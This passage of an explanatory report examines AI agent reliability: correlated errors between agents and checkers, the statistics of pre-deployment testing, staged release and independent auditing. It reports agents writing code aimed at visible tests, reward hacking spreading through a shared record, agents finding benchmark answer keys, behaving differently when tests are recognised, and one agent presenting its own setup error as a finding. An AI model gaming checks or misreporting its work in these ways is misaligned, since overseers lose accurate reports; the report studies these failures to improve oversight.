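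Using a different company's agent often did not prevent shared errors. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong support for the method. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and voting removed its effect. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The others failed 416 times on average and never more than 419, probably because two of their three members usually shared the most common mistake, the geometric one, so voting did not remove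 it.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
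|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure how often a comparison of answers would miss a joint failure. If two models are both wrong in 5.5% of cases and agree in 60% of those, the comparison misses an error in 3.3% of all cases. The percentages aren't values of $\rho$, which depends on how often both models are wrong.

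Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared errors make a checker less useful whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but some models from different companies were almost identical. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

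More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, counting different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

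Despite this trend, better models can fail together less often. If two models are each wrong 40% of the time with $\rho = 0.2$, both are wrong in 20.8% of cases. If their successors are each wrong 10% of the time with $\rho = 0.5$, both are wrong in only 5.5%. But the newer checker misses 55% of the agent's errors, compared with 52% for the older one, so all of the improvement in this example comes from the agent making fewer errors.

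Similarity also biases a model that grades others. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

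These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, but models' errors also correlate in less artificial work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### When an agent tests its own work

A coding agent often writes a program, writes the tests and then reports that all of them pass. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe three ways in which such a report can mislead:

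- The agent writes code that satisfies the visible tests but doesn't do what the specification requires.
- It misreads the specification, and both the code and the tests contain the same misreading.
- The code is correct, but the tests cover only what the agent thought of, so they won't catch a fault that someone introduces later.

To detect the first problem, testers can hide some tests from the agent and compare its results on the hidden and visible tests. Sion and April cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which leading agents passed the visible tests for large programs but failed hidden ones that combined several features. The gap grew with the size of the code.

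Their own experiment found no such gap. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. It wrote each service five times, and all 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. To measure how good the agent's own tests were, the researchers ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. They then had other agents write tests without seeing the first agent's conversation or tests.

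| Author of the tests | Faults detected in five runs |
|---|---|
| The builder | 196 of 230 |
| The same model, starting afresh | 221 of 230 |
| GPT-5.5, starting afresh | 200 of 230 |

These figures correct a defect in the researchers' software, which had wrongly rejected many valid tests. The ranking was similar before the correction.

Two of the faults that the builder missed concerned a user's identity. One affected the key that prevents double payment. This key should be tied to the customer, so that it still works if the customer logs out and tries again. The builder's code did this correctly, but its tests never checked it, so they all still passed when the researchers planted a version that tied the key to a single login.

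The same model did better as a tester when it worked only from the specification and the finished code. Using a model from another company, GPT-5.5, added little, but the experiment compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The evidence is also limited because most of the 46 faults were equally easy for all the testers to find.

Sion and April propose a procedure for deciding when software is ready for release:

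1. Before anyone writes code, a person approves a "Verification Contract" that lists what the software must be shown to do and what evidence will count.
2. A separate verifier writes tests from the specification alone. Nobody may change these later.
3. The verifier then reads the code and adds tests for its weak points, for example by making small changes to the code and checking whether a test fails.
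4. If a test fails, the builder sees the input and the wrong result, but not the test itself, so that it can't tailor its code to the test.
5. The verifier reports what it has and hasn't established for each requirement, and a person decides whether to release the software.

The experiment tested steps 2 to 4, but not the contract or the report. In the condition that combined steps 2 and 3, most of the detected faults turned up in both. Another 27 turned up only in step 2, and 7 only in step 3.

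The experiment also shows why a person should make the final decision. Even after the software fix, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked eight of the 15 correct programs. Many of the invalid tests required behavior that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with unusual characters.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The formula for joint failure treats $\rho$ as fixed, but it can rise if agents read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how a faulty check can cause this. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one test required a wrong answer, and told them not to write code that targets particular tests and to report any task that couldn't be completed. But an automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, and agents could see their teammates' programs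 in a shared record, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

When the record contained one accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The faulty check accepted one bad program, and seeing that label led other agents to write more programs that the same check would accept. Agents can do this without a hidden aim. In their written reasoning, they often cited the earlier acceptance as a sign that the approach was allowed.

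Correcting the label only partly helped. With a line in the record about an audit reversing the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, a model that reviewed the code approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. The weakness was that other agents could still read the cheats after the review.

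Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Most of the experiments used a single model, and every task contained a test that a program could pass only by cheating. The percentages therefore don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, but they do support Vaid's advice to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A shop whose agents read old refund records should likewise remove or correct bad refunds before another agent uses them as examples.

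### Ways to make a checker different

The simplest remedy is to use a checker from another model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's judgement of whether a claim was true with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of these joint failures would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent.

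Measuring how models differ may work better than going by their family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a program compressed their responses together. Responses with similar structure compress better as a pair. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study, and groups of five chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote. The gain is modest, but choosing models this way requires no answer key.

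A checker can also work from different information. Sion and April's results suggest that even the same model finds more faults if it doesn't see the builder's conversation. For a refund, the checker should receive the customer's message and the list of orders, but not which order the agent chose or why. Withholding the agent's choice won't help if the list is wrong, so the checker might also consult the courier's delivery record.

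Deterministic checks, such as a program that compares the refund with the purchase price, usually fail for different reasons than the agent does. A wrong price in the database can cause an error, but misread messages and fatigue can't. If the agent's model also writes the checking program, however, the program may contain the model's misinterpretation of the policy.

Any check based on the same specification as the work can inherit the specification's faults. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some programs failed because the specification didn't say which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and the two gave different results after rounding. Separate specifications can expose such gaps. Two employees could each turn the shop's refund policy into exact rules and apply them to old complaints. Wherever their results differ, the policy is unclear or one of the employees has misread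 it. The employees have to work separately. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages. They considered these specifications independent only in form, because one person had written all three.

### A strong, similar checker or a weak, different one

A checker's own accuracy matters too, so one that differs more from the agent isn't always better. Two systems can't fail together more often than the more accurate one fails, so a checker that is wrong in 1% of cases lets through errors in at most 1% of cases, however similar it is to the agent.

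Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop can choose between these checkers:

| Checker | Error rate | $\rho$ | Both wrong | Only the checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, similar | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Weaker, independent | 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Weaker, somewhat similar | 20% | 0.2 | 4.4% | 15.6% |

The weaker checker lets fewer errors through only if $\rho$ is below about 0.15. It also raises many more false alarms, since it disagrees with the agent in about one in six of the cases the agent gets right.

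Gorbett and colleagues' measurements suggest that using a different model family rarely brings the correlation that low on its own. They found correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With these values, the 5% checker from the agent's own family would let errors through in 2.9% of cases, and the 20% checker from another family would do so in 5.1%. If both checkers had the 5% rate, the one from the other family would be the better choice, letting errors through in 2.2% of cases.

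Direct comparisons also give little support for choosing a checker solely because it comes from a different developer. In *RubricRefine* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 86.1% of tasks when a Claude model checked its plans and on 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding weaker models can make results worse. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

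A weaker checker is more useful when its errors have different causes from the agent's and its false alarms do little harm. An employee may be worse than the agent at finding clauses in a long policy, but can phone the customer to ask which kettle broke. The shop might accept 18 unnecessary calls per 100 refunds if each refund were an irreversible payment of £5,000, but it would do better with the stronger model for refunds of £10.

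The shop can make this choice without knowing $\rho$ by measuring each checker's detection and false-alarm rates on past refunds, as it would for a self-check. Of 100 refunds that the agent got wrong, the stronger checker in the example would catch about 62 and the weaker, independent one about 80. A difference this large would show up in most samples of that size.

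## What tests before deployment can and cannot show

The shop can test the refund agent on past complaints before it handles real money, just as it can test a checker on past refunds. Suppose the shop gives the agent 300 old complaints and it gets every refund right. The agent may be excellent, but an agent that fails on average once in 200 refunds would also get all 300 right 22% of the time.

### What a clean record proves

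If an agent fails in a share $p$ of runs, it gets $n$ independent runs right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the tests with no failures.

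| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the shop would need about 470 runs instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1%.

Large tests are affordable for some kinds of work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, paid $75 for 63 runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on web programming tasks, or about $1.20 per run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $3,600 and 30,000 runs about $36,000. Someone also has to check whether each result is right. If an employee needs three minutes to check a refund, checking 30,000 takes 1,500 hours.

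The bound also assumes that runs are independent, which is often untrue in ordinary test plans. If the shop tries 30 complaints ten times each, it may learn little more from the 300 runs than it would from 30, because agents often succeed or fail on the same case every time. The bound would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

Test cases must also resemble the ones the agent will handle. Suppose 5% of customers have bought the same product twice, and the agent picks the wrong order for half of them. Its failure rate is then at least 2.5%, but a test without such customers would not reveal the problem.

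*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, meaning it worked on live cases but its decisions had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test on a few dozen ordinary customers can easily miss such a fault, but a tester who suspects the accents can find it with one well-chosen name. However, cases chosen to expose faults can't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because they are deliberately unlike the usual mix.

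Tuan and Sanyal automatically generate targeted test cases from a formal description of an industry's rules. These cases covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, leaving about half untested. Cases built around invented types of customer covered 33.1%. The targeted cases had no clear advantage over cases that a model wrote from a plain prompt.

Another assumption is that the tester recognises every failure. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. One project required a 3D model and a rendered picture of a bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would have counted the project as a success.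 The center built an automatic judge that opens the files as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

The agent must also stay the same throughout the test. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions after a failure, the earlier successes came from a different agent, so the count starts again.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than shops do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. That one failure would give only a rough estimate of the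 rate.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug that testing revealed, recording how the failure rate fell, and projecting the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the standard for aircraft and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

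These figures assume software that receives ten inputs per second. If a system receives only one input per day, and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 16 months. Test time depends on how many decisions the system has to get right and how quickly testers can try them, so Butler and Finelli's conclusion is weaker for an agent that makes a few thousand decisions a year.

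The shop can still have the same problem with its worst mistakes. Suppose it pays 10,000 refunds a year and wants a 90% chance of a year in which the agent never pays out £50,000 by mistake. The agent can then make that mistake at most about once in 95,000 refunds. Showing this would take about 285,000 test runs without the mistake, whereas a £200 cap in the harness rules it out without any test runs.

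Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing can't establish extremely high dependability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. A Bayesian calculation shows why. It starts with what the tester believes before the test and updates that belief with the results. Suppose the tester considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $m$ are clean too is

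$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After an agent has handled 300 refunds without error, there is an even chance that it will handle the next 301 without error, but only a 9% chance that it will do so for the next 3,000. An error-free record therefore supports confidence over about as many future cases as it already covers.

A tester who starts with more confidence in the agent will also end with more, but much of that confidence comes from the starting opinion, which needs its own justification, such as a simple design or a proof. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

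### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers often give an agent several attempts at each task and summarise the results in one of two ways. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts. The measure pass^k is the share that it completes in all $k$ attempts. If the agent has a chance $p_t$ of completing task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

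$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

The following three agents all succeed in 90% of their runs, but they differ in how their failures are spread over the tasks:

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | nearly 100% | 58% |
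| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs can have a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%. The value is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail. Raising the average success rate to the power of eight gives this lowest value, so it understates the consistency of an agent that fails mostly on a few tasks.

Kryukov and Petrov's results illustrate the difference. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted each of 21 tasks three times, succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, and completed 20 tasks at least once. The task it never completed accounts for three of its five failures. The other two failures fell on one or two tasks, so it completed 18 or 19 tasks on all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail at every task, it would have completed only about 16 on all three attempts.

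The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. An agent that writes mathematical proofs can discard them because a proof checker picks out a valid one, so pass@k fits that work. A shop can't discard wrong refunds that its agent has already issued, so it needs to know pass^k. Even pass^k covers only repeated attempts at the same tasks, and a refund agent mostly handles new ones.

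### Small gains in reliability over two years

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied whether agents have become more dependable as well as more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where agents issue refunds and change bookings.

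Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divided reliability into four dimensions and measured these in twelve ways.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared the results, actions and costs. | Little improvement |
| Robustness | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. | Modest gains with reworded instructions, and scores already near the maximum otherwise |
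| Predictability | They asked the agent after each task how confident it was. | Confidence closer to the actual success rate, but mixed results in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated the harm. | Markedly fewer violations |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and almost not at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach the same task. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

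The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe behind many harmless runs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own website, gives the scores for each agent. These are the results for the agents with the lowest and highest overall scores:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
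|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The overall score has grown slowly partly because a third of it measures robustness, which has almost no room to rise. Even the lowest-ranked agent scores 0.92 for robustness. Predictability nearly doubled between these two agents. The claim that agents have become little more reliable is therefore strongest for consistency.

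The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different harness might change the results. The researchers turned off random word sampling in models that allow it, so the same agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### An agent that always fails

The consistency of results has its own formula. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its score on that task is

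$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$. A refund agent that never completed a refund would be perfectly consistent.

Princeton states this openly, and it is a reasonable definition of consistency, since a shop can plan around an agent that always fails on the same cases. But the score doesn't measure quality. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent results, higher than 10 of the 14 more accurate agents. Most of that score must come from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

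Five runs per task also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because the results sometimes agree by luck.

An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. It gave 0 to any task on which the runs didn't all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that alternated between success and failure. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it before final publication.

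### Whether more autonomy calls for more reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does alone, the more reliable it needs to be. A bad suggestion is merely annoying when a programmer reviews it, but when an agent acts without review, each failure has real consequences. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

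Tuan and Sanyal turn this into a rule with four levels of autonomy, from suggesting actions to working alone within set limits. Each higher level requires more test cases and a higher pass mark. They present the rule as a design requirement and don't derive the numbers from evidence.

The argument assumes that reviewers catch most mistakes. If an employee catches 90% of wrong refunds, the agent must make 90% fewer errors before the shop can remove the employee without losing more money. If the employee catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, 14% fewer errors is enough. An agent with a careless reviewer therefore needs to be almost as reliable as one with no reviewer. The shop should base its standard on how many errors its reviewers catch rather than on whether the plan includes a reviewer.

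Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be studied separately from capability. They accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, since an agent that never failed would be consistent and could be completely and correctly confident. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

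The objection is stronger than they acknowledge, at least for consistency, because a capable enough agent must be consistent even if it still makes some mistakes. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its consistency score can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. At 80% accuracy, the score could be as low as 0.36, but at 99% it is at least 0.96.

High accuracy means that an agent rarely fails, but it doesn't limit how severe the failures are. Two agents that handle a shop's refunds may each get 99% of them right, but one may make mistakes of £40 and the other of £50,000. They may also differ in whether their confidence drops on the cases they get wrong, which determines whether the shop can send those cases to a person. These differences are good reasons to measure more than accuracy, even in very capable agents.

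### Tests with wrong answers

A test can also score answers incorrectly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. The agents were much more accurate on those 26 tasks than on all 50. Their confidence also matched their results better, because the faulty key had marked right answers wrong and so made confident agents look overconfident.

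These flaws are not unusual. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has begun to review benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it recently found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

Corrections to an answer key tend to raise an agent's score, because people usually recheck a solution when the agent disagrees with it. If the agent makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, the two answers match and nobody rechecks them. A fair audit would also recheck some matching answers.

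Errors in the answer key matter more when failures are rare. If 2% of the answers in the shop's test are wrong, an agent that never fails will appear to fail on about 2% of refunds. Until someone examines each apparent failure, the shop can't use the test to show a failure rate below 0.1%, however many times it runs it.

### Tests that agents recognise

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. A model may do this without planning to deceive anyone, for example because it saw the test or its answers during training, or because it learned from graded exercises to respond in whatever way usually earns a high score.

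The GAIA benchmark gave agents several unintended clues. Princeton researchers found that the names of a task's folders revealed the benchmark's name, and that a file the agent could access contained the correct answer. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that had published the answers. The researchers removed the answer and the benchmark's name and blocked the common websites, but the incident shows how easily a benchmark meant to test research skill can end up measuring whether agents can find the answer key.

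More runs don't solve this problem. If an agent gets 0.1% of refunds wrong when the complaint looks artificial and 2% wrong when it looks real, a test with 3,000 artificial complaints will estimate only the 0.1% rate. The shop can reduce the difference by using real complaints that no model has seen, with ordinary names, dates and spelling mistakes. It can also run the agent in shadow mode on live complaints and compare the error rate there with the rate in the test. A large gap would be a warning, whether the agent could tell it was being tested or the test was unrealistic in some other way.

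### Conditions that change after the test

Even a good test applies only to the system tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model caused fewer unintended outcomes than other leading models on computer tasks selected to provoke bad behaviour. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI used a generic harness without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its own products normally have. That is a sensible way to compare models, but the results can overestimate the failure rate of a product with more safeguards and underestimate that of one with more dangerous tools.

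An agent's environment also changes after deployment. Databases move, tools return data in a new format, and developers replace the underlying model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, in environments where testers can rename fields, reorder data and make tools fail. Most agents in their study handled such changes well, but the researchers note that they tried only some of the changes that occur in practice.

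A change in customers can matter as much as a change in software. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.2% of ordinary refunds wrong but 5% of gift refunds, because the person complaining about a gift isn't the buyer. If gifts rise from 2% of refunds in November to 40% in January, the overall error rate rises from 0.3% to 2.1% even though the agent hasn't changed. A test on November's complaints would therefore underestimate January's error rate.

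### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and useful work by giving models its own employees' tasks. In the latest trial, in November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

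An October round included six slightly older models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The agent then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Someone who read only its report could easily have believed the finding.

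The chances of meeting independent requirements multiply, as do the chances of completing each step of a run. If a task has ten such requirements, an agent that meets each one 65% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time, and one that meets each 95% of the time finishes it about 60% of the time. As agents get better at meeting each requirement, the share of acceptable work can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

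According to Hong and colleagues, models can appear more capable on benchmarks than they are in real work, partly because many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch's own tasks required the models to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

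Eleven tasks from one institute can't establish how useful agents are elsewhere. The rule for clean records also applies to unbroken failure. If an agent fails all 11 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 24%, even if the tasks are a fair sample of the work. Epoch had also removed a basic chart task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, the remaining ones will always make agents look unready.

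Agents have improved quickly on freelance projects, but from a low level. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Neither figure matches the impression given by time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks. A shop that wants to know whether an agent can handle refunds will learn more from testing it on 300 complaints from the shop's own customers than from any of these numbers.

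### Staged release

Tests before deployment can't reproduce all the conditions of real use, so developers can keep testing while they release an agent gradually. Each stage gives the agent more freedom, based on evidence from the stage before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to live work.

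The refund agent could start in shadow mode and then handle real refunds of up to £200, with supervision that loosens in three stages:

| Refunds | What the employee does | Upper bound at the end of the stage if the employee finds no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each refund before the agent pays it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each payment during the one-day hold | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week | Falls as the samples accumulate |

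Even if the first stage produced no mistakes, a shop that started with no opinion about the failure rate would calculate, using the Bayesian formula, only a 20% chance that the next 400 refunds would also be free of mistakes. The second stage is therefore also part of the test. The £200 limit keeps each mistake small while there is still little evidence.

The bounds depend on the employee recognising every wrong refund, which automation bias makes doubtful. Some mistakes may also be discovered only when a customer complains weeks later, after the agent has moved to a later stage. And the results would apply only to refunds of this kind. If the shop also let the agent settle supplier disputes, 500 good refunds would be little evidence of how well it would handle those disputes.

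In the last stage, checking small samples is a slow way to detect sudden changes. Suppose the shop checks 20 of its 500 weekly refunds, and a model update raises the error rate to 2%. Each weekly sample has a 33% chance of containing a wrong refund. The shop would need three weeks on average to find an error, and by then the agent would have issued about 30 wrong refunds. If the shop instead checked 100 refunds in the first week after every update, it would have an 87% chance of finding an error that week.

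## Who does the testing, with what access and under which rules

The employee who tests the refund agent may also have written its instructions. An employee who misread the policy when writing them will probably misread it again when judging a refund. The employee may also test less thoroughly if the manager wants the agent in use before Christmas. AI developers who test their own models face the same problems, with much more money at stake.

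### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying critical software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as Sion and April note.

Technical independence means that the testers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of what it should do. People who have worked on a design together tend to share blind spots that newcomers may not have. Independence makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers working separately at two universities made some of the same mistakes.

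Managerial independence means that the testers answer to someone outside the development team, choose their own tests and report the results without needing permission. It protects them from pressure to keep a release on schedule, and it stops the developer from choosing which results people see. For example, an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of handling 300 test refunds without an error. A developer who runs ten such tests has about a 40% chance of at least one error-free test, and could publish only that one.

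Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the testers' budget. Otherwise the developer can end a test early when the results look bad, or hire a more lenient tester next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

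Sion and April apply the same three conditions to a model that checks another model's work. The checker shouldn't have access to the builder's conversation, the builder's software shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the checker, and the checker's reward shouldn't depend on the builder's success. A refund agent that chooses when to call a second model for review fails the second, managerial condition, because the agent decides which refunds the second model checks.

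### What outsiders lack

Outsiders usually know less about a system than its developer does. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It worked unpaid and drafted the public summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. METR was therefore more independent financially than technically or managerially.

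Timing also limits what outsiders can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a developer may use the model internally long before its release. Apollo also says the risk depends as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, a test in the week of release can't prevent harm that happened during training.

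Outside testing also takes time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in eleven weeks, so an assessment this long is partly out of date when it appears.

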